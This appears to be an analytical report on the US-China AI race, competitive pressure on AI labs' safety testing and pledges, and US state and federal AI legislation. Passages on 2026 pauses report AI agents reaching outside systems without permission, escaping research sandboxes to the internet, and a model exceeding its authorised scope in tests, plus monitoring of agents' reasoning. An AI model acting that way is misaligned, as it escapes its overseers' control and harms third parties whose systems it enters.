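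These figures give a rough idea of how long the lead might last. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, it adds a little over three months to the lead, or about half that after accounting for distillation. China would have to cut the American advantage from 16-fold to fourfold to halve the current lead. That would take a long time at the growth rates Heffernan reports for capital spending, about 80% a year in China and 76% in the United States. Better copying could shrink the lead sooner, while AI that speeds up its own development could widen it.

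The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart tested the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese model from Moonshot AI, and found them significantly below those of the latest American frontier models. This is the most useful comparison for national security because it measures a dangerous ability directly, but it covers only one model and one kind of danger. A weaker model can also do more harm than a stronger one if more people can misuse it, and Kimi K3's safeguards are easier to remove because Moonshot has released its weights.

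China does better by token count, the measure Sriram Krishnan proposed for the White House. On OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models, Chinese models handled about 69% of the tokens processed by the top 50 models in late October, according to OhmyNews. Customers still spent more on American models. OpenRouter's data also leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly, so it can't show who leads the world market. Still, officials who want market share have more reason to worry about China than officials who want to reach AGI first.

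No one can measure how large a lead is enough. Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* explains that evaluations keep showing China behind, but people find other reasons for alarm and mistake China's ambitions for achievements or its resources for useful capabilities.

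### The summits and the AI dialogue

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. In Washington in September, they agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

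In November, Bessent said the two governments would use the channel to warn each other promptly of serious incidents, and that he expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also said that neither side should have illusions about their differences, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

On 19 November the two presidents met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese state news agency gave a more general account, in which Xi said that the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control" (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In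 Military Situations* (2026)). In 2024 Biden and Xi had reached a narrower but more official agreement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, which both governments included in their written accounts.

Neither summit limited how fast anyone may develop AI. When asked how the military agreement fitted with winning the race, Bessent said the two were separate and that "we must stay ahead" (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Trump announced "joint guardrails" and repeated his September claim that whoever wins AI wins. Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres.

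The talks are weak evidence about whether China is racing, because countries in an arms race also negotiate. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic arms in 1972 and kept adding warheads to their missiles. The talks could still help the two governments manage the risks. An incident channel might stop one from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, and sharing test methods would help both check any later agreement to slow down.

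### Earlier mistakes about rivals

During the Second World War, physicists who had fled Europe feared that Germany, where chemists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, would build an atomic bomb first. This sensible fear helped start the Manhattan Project. But in 1942 the German authorities decided against a full-scale bomb programme, and in late 1944 an Allied intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg which showed that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The American project continued anyway. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left when he learned that the Germans had given up, but hardly any of his colleagues did. The United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

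Like the Manhattan Project, an AI project that began out of fear of a rival may not stop when the fear proves unfounded. Otherwise the comparison is poor. The Allies were fighting a secretive enemy, whereas Chinese companies publish their models and anyone can test them. Rendall and colleagues see nothing yet in AI like the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. Germany had also largely given up on the bomb, while Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI.

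The "missile gap" of the 1950s is a closer match. In 1957 the US Air Force forecast that the Soviet Union would have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1960, several hundred more than America planned to deploy, according to Minval Politika. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union had between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force had based its forecast on what Soviet factories could produce, not on what the Soviet Union had chosen to build. Qian describes much the same error in complaining that people mistake China's resources for capabilities.

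The mistaken belief that the Soviet Union had more missiles also helped to make it true. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on this "missile gap", and he expanded the American arsenal even after he learned that the United States was ahead. The Soviet Union expanded its own arsenal, and by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. The American build-up was only one cause, since the Soviet humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 also gave Moscow a reason to catch up.

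The missile gap differs from the AGI case in two important ways. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the American overestimate of Soviet missiles by boasting that his factories turned them out like sausages, while Beijing says little about AGI. Satellites could also settle the question in 1961 because missile launchers stood in the open, whereas a photograph of a data centre doesn't show whether its chips are training a more powerful model or answering customers' questions.

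Governments have also underestimated rivals. On 20 September 1949 the CIA judged that the Soviet Union would most probably have its first atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets had already tested one three weeks earlier. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had helped Soviet scientists catch up, much as distillation now helps Chinese developers.

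## Whether competition has sped up releases and cut safety work at AI companies

American AI companies compete more closely with one another than with China. Their executives decide when to launch a model and how long to test it first, so if racing displaces safety work anywhere, the companies' conduct should show it. They have launched models earlier and weakened promises because of rivals. But in 2026 several also stopped training or held back a model, and at least some of those decisions were expensive.

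### How quickly the lead changes hands

For about a year after its release in March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined measure of model capability. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The lead has changed hands 17 times since GPT-4 lost it in early 2024, and the median lead has lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

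These figures show how close the competitors are, not how much they are hurrying. Suppose one company releases a new best model every six months. If three others catch up and do the same, with all four companies' launches evenly spaced, the lead changes every six and a half weeks even though no company has sped up. The median is also calculated per model, so it gets shorter when a company replaces its own leading model.

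The seven weeks matter more as a measure of how much a company loses by delaying a release. In 2023 OpenAI could have held GPT-4 back for two more months and still led for most of a year, but a company that holds back its best model for two months now may never lead with it.

### Launches brought forward

Most evidence that a rival changed a particular launch date comes from journalists citing unnamed sources. The earliest case is ChatGPT. TIME later reported that Anthropic had finished an early version of its chatbot Claude in the summer of 2022 but decided not to release it, partly for fear of setting off a race. That autumn, according to The Atlantic, a rumour spread at OpenAI that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and OpenAI's leaders told staff to launch their own in about two weeks. The rumour therefore helped prompt ChatGPT's launch, and Anthropic's restraint delayed the race by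 a few months at most.

In May 2024 OpenAI launched GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks into a single week to meet the launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In December 2025, after Google's Gemini 3 had beaten OpenAI's models on many tests, Altman declared a "code red", and The Verge reported that OpenAI had moved up the release of GPT-5.2, which had been planned for later that month. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, said that the company had been working on the model for a long time and that the code red was not why it came out that week.

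The best-known case involving China is weaker evidence that competition sped up releases than it seems. After DeepSeek's R1 drew wide attention in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". OpenAI's next model, o3-mini, came out at the end of January, as OpenAI had said in December it would. Altman may have moved other products forward, but the promise was also good publicity for OpenAI after a cheaper competitor had embarrassed it.

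The reported changes to release dates were days or weeks, which is short compared with the time it takes to develop a model. But companies do much of their safety testing in the last weeks before a launch, so this testing is the work most likely to be cut short.

### Shorter tests and late reports

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for about six months before releasing it, and one person who worked on those tests said that testers found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. Some testers of o3, a later model, had less than a week. The newspaper's sources blamed competitive pressure, while OpenAI said that automated tests had made its work more efficient. METR also wrote that it had tested o3 in a relatively short time before its release.

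OpenAI tested its models for longest when it had almost no competition and cut the time as rivals caught up, as critics of the race would predict. But GPT-4 was also a much bigger step than most later models, and a company that releases several models a year changes less each time. Shorter tests are reasonable if the new model can do little that the last one couldn't. However, they would miss a danger that takes two months to find, and the public would already have the model by then.

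Companies have also published safety reports late or not at all. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety report weeks later, saying the first version was experimental. xAI launched Grok 4 that July without a report and published one in August. OpenAI issued none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the company's safety tests at launch, when a warning would be most useful, though the delay doesn't show that the company skipped the tests. Lack of money can't explain late or missing reports, because a report takes very little work compared with training a model.

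Departures from safety teams are harder to interpret, because people who leave in anger may not be representative and those who stay have reasons to keep quiet. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI had promised his team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023. Fortune, citing unnamed sources, reported that the team never received it.

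In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak, who had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, said the company told him it fired him for how he communicated with METR (The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026)). He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. OpenAI said the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had never fired anyone for raising concerns.

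Outsiders can't tell who is right, and neither account shows that competition caused the dismissals. In its reply, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI accepted the researchers' view that keeping advanced models open to monitoring "requires an industry-wide commitment". This agreement is more informative than the dispute, because it suggests both sides doubt that one company would reliably do this while its rivals do not.

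### Promises that depend on rivals

The companies' written policies are better evidence because the companies give their own reasons in them. Under most of these policies, if a model becomes able to do something dangerous, the company must put certain safeguards in place before going further.

AI companies' safety policies have come to allow broader exceptions based on what competitors do. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In October 2024 it widened the exception to cover cases where any other developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that whether it adopted its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

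OpenAI followed in April 2025. Its Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, now lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

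Anthropic then removed the pledge itself. Until February 2026 it had promised not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, even if that meant pausing. In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It admits that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it dropped the pledge because of what it expected its competitors to do.

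The new policy still commits Anthropic to delay its most advanced models in two situations:

- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. It will then wait until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained, unless it stops believing that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that all its competitors with such models can make that case. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

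Anthropic has not promised to delay if the race is close and even one competitor is careless, which is the case that critics of racing worry about most. It kept an appendix on competitors when it revised the policy in July.

The case is not remote, either. The commitments in version 3.0 apply to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. In November, METR estimated a roughly twofold speed-up at Anthropic, which is close to that threshold, although not all of the speed-up was due to AI.

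Anthropic's announcement also gave reasons other than competition. Anthropic (2026) said that its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone, such as security against the most capable state hackers, which RAND calls "currently not possible". A company without rivals would face both problems too, but it could wait until somebody solved them, whereas Anthropic expected to fall behind if it waited. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (PC Gamer). In a statement to Business Insider, the company cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation (Firstpost).

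Anthropic also blamed a political climate that put competitiveness ahead of safety. Talk of a race in Washington may therefore have weakened Anthropic's policy indirectly, by making it less likely that a law would hold all AI companies to the same standard. This is only Anthropic's account, and a company that wants to drop an expensive promise has reason to blame the government.

Even so, the change removed less safety work than the headlines implied. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, expresses a "rather negative" first reaction but finds that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing protections. Anthropic says it introduced those protections without unreasonable burden. The new policy also adds regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases. The company gave up a promise about how it would behave later, when safety measures might be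 much more burdensome.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes an admission that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing alone. A participant replies that Anthropic employees had said so more than a dozen times. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close outside observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some call any laboratory's safety commitments worthless. If competitors share that view, voluntary restraint becomes harder, because it depends on each company believing the others.

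### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The widest comparison of the companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, the American nonprofit behind the 2023 open letter that called for a pause. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using public documents and a survey of the companies. The institute then averaged the experts' grades.

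| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

Four of the eight companies in both editions fell, and one rose. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Stuart Russell, one of the seven reviewers, said the capabilities race had "become more extreme".

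The letter grades exaggerate some of the changes. The institute appears to round scores down, so OpenAI fell to a C with 2.28, when 2.3 would have kept its C+. The new edition also added indicators for military use and safety incidents, and a company can lose points on these without having changed its testing. Existential safety, the planning for AI that escapes human control, is still the worst area. The best grade is now a D+, and in the previous edition Fortune (2025) reported that every company got a D or an F.

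The three leading companies scored best on the index, and Mistral, which is far from the frontier, scored worst. We would expect the opposite if competition were the main cause of poor safety. The ranking shows that competition explains little of the difference between companies, but it doesn't show that competition is harmless, because the leaders have more money and attract more scrutiny, and the index rewards disclosure. The reviewers noticed that several companies had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe, which suggests that regulation can counteract competitive pressure.

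The institute is not neutral. It says the index is meant to counter the competitive pressures that favour profit over safety, and its chair, Max Tegmark, said alongside the results that companies are "sprinting toward a cliff" (Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026)). Companies score higher on two indicators by answering the institute's own survey and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence that it organised. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer the survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, and Mistral says the framework does not suit its approach. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely any model behaves in use.

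The reviewers also worked from evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect events later that summer. The institute's website listed no newer edition in early December.

### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had reached outside systems without permission. Over the next three months both companies stopped some of their work, OpenAI shelved a model, and Mark Zuckerberg cited a delay at Meta.

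| Company | What it stopped or held back | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August | Unauthorised access by agents, and signs that its model Astra was dangerously good at hacking |
| Anthropic, August | Outside cyber evaluations and higher-risk training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Unauthorised access by agents |
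| OpenAI, September | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | A further case of unauthorised access |
| OpenAI, September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved | Failure in internal safety tests |
| Meta, 2026 | Release of its Muse model | Several months | Safety and security concerns |

OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting its new security standards caused "great cost and delays" to its research. It isolated risky training from the internet, began checking models' activity at every step, and expected staff to stop a run within 30 minutes if they could not rule out a serious breach. It also started to rewrite its Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

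The September pause was broader but shorter. OpenAI had its own agents look for ways out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the live internet (The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). After repairs, it resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, but announced this only on 23 October. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*.

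The three-week silence matters because, in the models of mutual restraint, companies can slow down together only if each can quickly see whether the others have stopped. For most of October, a rival that relied on OpenAI's public statements would have thought the pause was still in place.

### Whether the pauses count against the race

These decisions show that companies in a race do sometimes stop, contrary to the strongest version of the critics' claim. OpenAI accepted a two-week delay with no promise that its rivals would do the same. That is more than a quarter of the seven weeks for which a leading model typically stays ahead.

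But most of the pauses came after something had gone wrong. OpenAI has now told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A company whose agents are breaking into other people's computers faces lawsuits, angry customers and perhaps a criminal investigation, so OpenAI would have had good reason to stop even if it cared nothing for the wider danger. The worry about racing is that companies neglect risks *before* an accident, and OpenAI's own account gives that some support. It says that before July its monitoring did not cover all the training runs in which models used tools. It doesn't say whether this was because it lacked time, because monitoring was expensive, or because nobody had foreseen the danger.

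The August pause was partly a precaution, since the evidence about Astra came from tests and concerned harm the model had not yet done. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer example of precaution. Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests and that OpenAI held it back before public release. But OpenAI also had a commercial reason to do so, because few businesses would pay for an agent that exceeds its instructions. Anthropic probably gave up more sales when it limited its Mythos model to a handful of trusted organisations in April, since the model worked very well and the danger was in what customers might do with it. However, news that a model is too dangerous to sell can help a company raise money. Mint notes that dramatic hints of power support high valuations.

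Rivals seem to have gained little when companies held back work. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, soon after its first pause, and Anthropic had been holding back some work at about the same time. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 two days into OpenAI's second pause and took first place on one widely used index. But it must have finished nearly all the training before OpenAI stopped, so the pause can't have put it ahead. Meta had waited longest, yet its models had caught up with the leaders by October. The shelved model is the most likely exception, because customers who would have bought it in October had reason to look elsewhere, but there are no public figures on how many did.

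This evidence suggests that the companies have more room to slow down than they usually claim, at least for a few weeks. It is weaker evidence about a year-long pause, which would last through several new generations of their rivals' models. Nor does it show that they could pause often, since a company that lost fourteen days before every model, rather than just once, would fall steadily behind competitors that didn't.

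### What nobody can measure

The question would be easier to settle if companies published audited accounts of their safety spending. None of the figures they have volunteered is a substitute. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, but this is not monitoring's share of the company's total computing power. If the monitored tasks took a quarter of that total, the monitoring would take 5%.

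Even an audited total for safety work would need careful interpretation. If a company multiplied its computing power for ordinary research by ten and for safety by five, it could truthfully report a fivefold increase for safety, while critics could say that safety's share had roughly halved. Companies also disagree on what to count. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell, so the same work could be classed as safety or product development.

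The dispute over Leike's team shows why outsiders need more than promises. OpenAI promised the team a specific share of its computing power, but the public learned that the team may not have received it only after people talked to a reporter. Without reliable figures, the best evidence comes from particular decisions, and it shows that competition has moved some launches earlier, shortened some tests and weakened some pledges. It can't show whether the industry as a whole does less safety work than it would without a race. In absolute terms, the leading companies almost certainly do much more than they did in 2022.

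### American rivals and Chinese ones

Most of the competitive pressure comes from inside the United States. OpenAI reportedly launched ChatGPT because of competition from Anthropic, and GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 because of competition from Google. Epoch AI found in January 2026 that every model to lead its index since 2023 was American, so the models that replaced one another in the lead every seven weeks were not Chinese.

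The size of the leads also suggests that an executive who refuses to delay a launch by two weeks is far more likely to be worried about another American company than about DeepSeek. A two-week pause uses up more than a quarter of a typical stay at the top, but only about a fourteenth of a lead over China of six to seven months. Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the closed ones since January 2026, and even on that less favourable comparison the pause uses up only about an eighth of the lead. A rule that bound only American companies would therefore remove most of the pressure behind the cases described here, though it would leave the pressure from China in place if the delays became long.

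China could matter more in future because of how the companies have written their promises. The exceptions in Anthropic's and OpenAI's promises don't distinguish between American and Chinese competitors. Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals applies only if *all* rivals with comparable models are careful, and the Future of Life Institute found that DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai had published no safety framework. If one of them caught up, Anthropic would probably lack evidence that all its rivals were careful, and this commitment to delay would lapse. The same could happen without China, since xAI, an American company, also received an F.

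## Whether the race argument has changed laws

When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, it partly blamed a political climate in which no law would hold its rivals to the same standard. Congress had not passed such a law by early December 2026. Lobbyists and officials often say that such a law would let China get ahead, but a bill can fail for many other reasons. A politician who wants to protect a local industry may also talk about China because it sounds better. Asking what would probably have happened without the argument helps to judge whether it changed an outcome.

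### California's first attempt

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and created a state board to oversee them. The Assembly approved it by 41 votes to 9, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

Transformer reports that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI". The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, argued instead that the bill would have endangered California's place as the global hub of innovation, a concern that applies to competition from other states, such as Texas, as much as from China.

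Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. His *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024) mentions neither China nor AGI. His main objection was that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also worried about holding back innovation, and noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. But he disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in regulating risks to national security, which suggests that he was not motivated by a fear that state rules would help China.

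Newsom may have had reasons for vetoing SB 1047 that he left out of his public veto message. A year later he signed SB 53, which also covers models based on the amount of computation used to train them, so the size threshold can't have been his whole objection. The two bills differ more in what they require. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and would have let the state sue them over serious harm. SB 53 mainly requires them to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Most likely, Newsom objected to the burden on Californian companies, and he could have done so without considering China.

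### Two presidential orders

The race argument is even less necessary to explain President Trump's repeal of Biden's order. The Republican platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing Ideas" on AI. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office along with 77 other Biden actions, so he didn't need a special argument for this one. David Sacks later cited DeepSeek's R1 to defend the decision, but DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the repeal, so it can't have been the reason. The race may have mattered more afterwards, when the administration chose not to replace the reporting duties it had removed.

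Executive Order 14365, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025, relies on the race argument much more openly. It concerns preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump says the United States is "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that its companies can win only if they are free of cumbersome regulation. He does not mention China or AGI.

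He also argues that fifty sets of state AI rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, that some state laws make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and that some states regulate business outside their borders. None of these arguments depends on a foreign rival, and American businesses have made the first and third about state laws on many other products.

The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and directed the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose some of their money from a federal broadband programme. The order also called for a federal law to override state rules that conflict with the order's policy, but with exceptions for otherwise lawful rules on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI.

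A president can't repeal a state law, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argued within days of the order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard" in March 2026. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override state laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. A year after the order, no statute or court ruling supported it.

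Informal pressure worked better in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the state's House, proposed a bill that would have made the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It passed a House committee without dissent. On 12 February 2026, the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill died in the Senate. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Fiefia withdrew it and plans to bring it back.

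This is probably the clearest case in which an administration that believes in an AI race stopped a frontier safety law. But Republican state senators have reason to listen to a Republican White House whatever its argument, and the part of the letter that became public contains no mention of China.

### Colorado's retreat

Colorado's 2024 AI Act dealt with ordinary AI, requiring companies to guard against discrimination when they used it to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Executive Order 14365 singles out the Act on the grounds that it might force models to give false answers to avoid treating groups differently. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mostly requires companies to notify people. According to EPIC, the replacement removes "many important safety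 and testing requirements".

The lawsuits and the threat to broadband money gave Colorado good reasons to retreat, but it had begun retreating much earlier. Polis asked legislators to revise the act on the day he signed it in 2024, because he worried about its effect on the state's technology companies. In August 2025 legislators postponed it by several months. Even the federal attack was mainly about discrimination law. The race argument was at most a minor factor in Colorado's retreat, and the prospect of AGI was not a factor.

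### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Abiri records that supporters of this moratorium warned that the United States would otherwise lose the AI arms race to China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

Neither vote is good evidence of how many legislators the race argument persuaded. The moratorium was a small part of a huge tax and spending bill, and Marjorie Taylor Greene said after voting for the bill that she hadn't known the moratorium was in it. The Senate count exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's leading advocate there, voted to remove it after a compromise with his fellow Republican Marsha Blackburn collapsed. By then the moratorium was going to lose, and its supporters had nothing to gain by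 voting to keep it.

Blackburn objected that even the compromise could stop states from protecting children and artists. Many state attorneys general and governors, including Republicans, didn't want to lose their powers. All of them could accept the race argument and still object, since a senator can fear China and also want Tennessee to protect its musicians from voice cloning. The vote shows that fear of China didn't outweigh these concerns, even in a Republican Senate less than six months after DeepSeek's success alarmed Washington.

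### The states that went ahead

Three large states then adopted frontier safety laws. Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December, about a week after Trump had ordered the attorney general to challenge laws of this kind. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in May 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Connecticut's governor also signed a broad AI law, after the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) had asked him to veto it because it risked creating a "fragmented regulatory environment", as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports.

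These were defeats for the race argument, but smaller ones than the list suggests, because the industry still won concessions in the text. SB 53 leaves out the parts of SB 1047 that companies had disliked most. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it, would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban, cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million and brought the law close to California's.

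Fear of China may have contributed to these concessions. The complaint about fifty different sets of state rules explains them at least as well, because New York could address it most simply by copying California. Party loyalty explains less than one might expect, because although all three governors were Democrats, so was the governor who weakened Colorado's law, and a Republican wrote Utah's bill.

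### From a ceiling to a floor

Congress returned to preemption in June 2026, this time combining it with federal requirements for AI companies. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, while leaving them free to regulate how people use AI. Companies with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish plans for handling catastrophic risks, with fines of up to $1 million a day.

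The draft borrowed heavily from the state laws it would have displaced, as the law firm DLA Piper pointed out in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), according to Hendrix's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill does not distinguish federalizing laws from preempting them, so the Washington Examiner was probably wrong to report that the three states' laws would survive.

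Both sponsors made only a mild version of the race argument. Obernolte wanted the United States to continue to "lead the world in AI", and Trahan wanted to deal with threats "without smothering American innovation". Their opponents objected to the loss of state powers. Brad Carson of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation said the bill turned a floor for state laws into "a federal ceiling". A commission of House Democrats on AI rejected the draft within hours. Twelve days later, 203 state legislators from 42 states warned that companies would use the preemption clause to challenge other state laws in court. Even the sympathetic *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026), which called the bill the best federal framework so far, said its sweeping preemption made it do more harm than good.

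The sponsors broke up the draft and introduced the safety provisions on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office shows that, in seven weeks, they narrowed the limits on states and made the federal duties stricter. States would lose only the power to impose new duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The largest developers would have to give a licensed outside verifier access to their records at any time. The commerce secretary could suspend work on a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and for up to 90 days on a final finding. Disobeying could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

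In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, three of the bill's six sponsors mentioned American leadership or competitiveness in their statements. Only Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, mentioned adversaries, and she did so to support regulation. She said that an advanced AI system had just broken out of its developer's testing environment, and that America needed both innovation and guardrails to stay ahead. Abiri defends regulation on much the same grounds.

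On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws stricter than the federal one and override weaker ones. The new version also adds audits for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

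Talk of a race with China was as common in November as in June, so it can't explain why the bill became stricter. The Democrats' midterm victory is the obvious reason for the last change, but the earlier changes came before it. Bullock dates a shift in the whole debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's hacking abilities. Before that, he writes, the administration had spent months dismissing AI's national security risks. In early June Trump signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models. Evidence of danger seems to have influenced Washington more than any change in beliefs about China.

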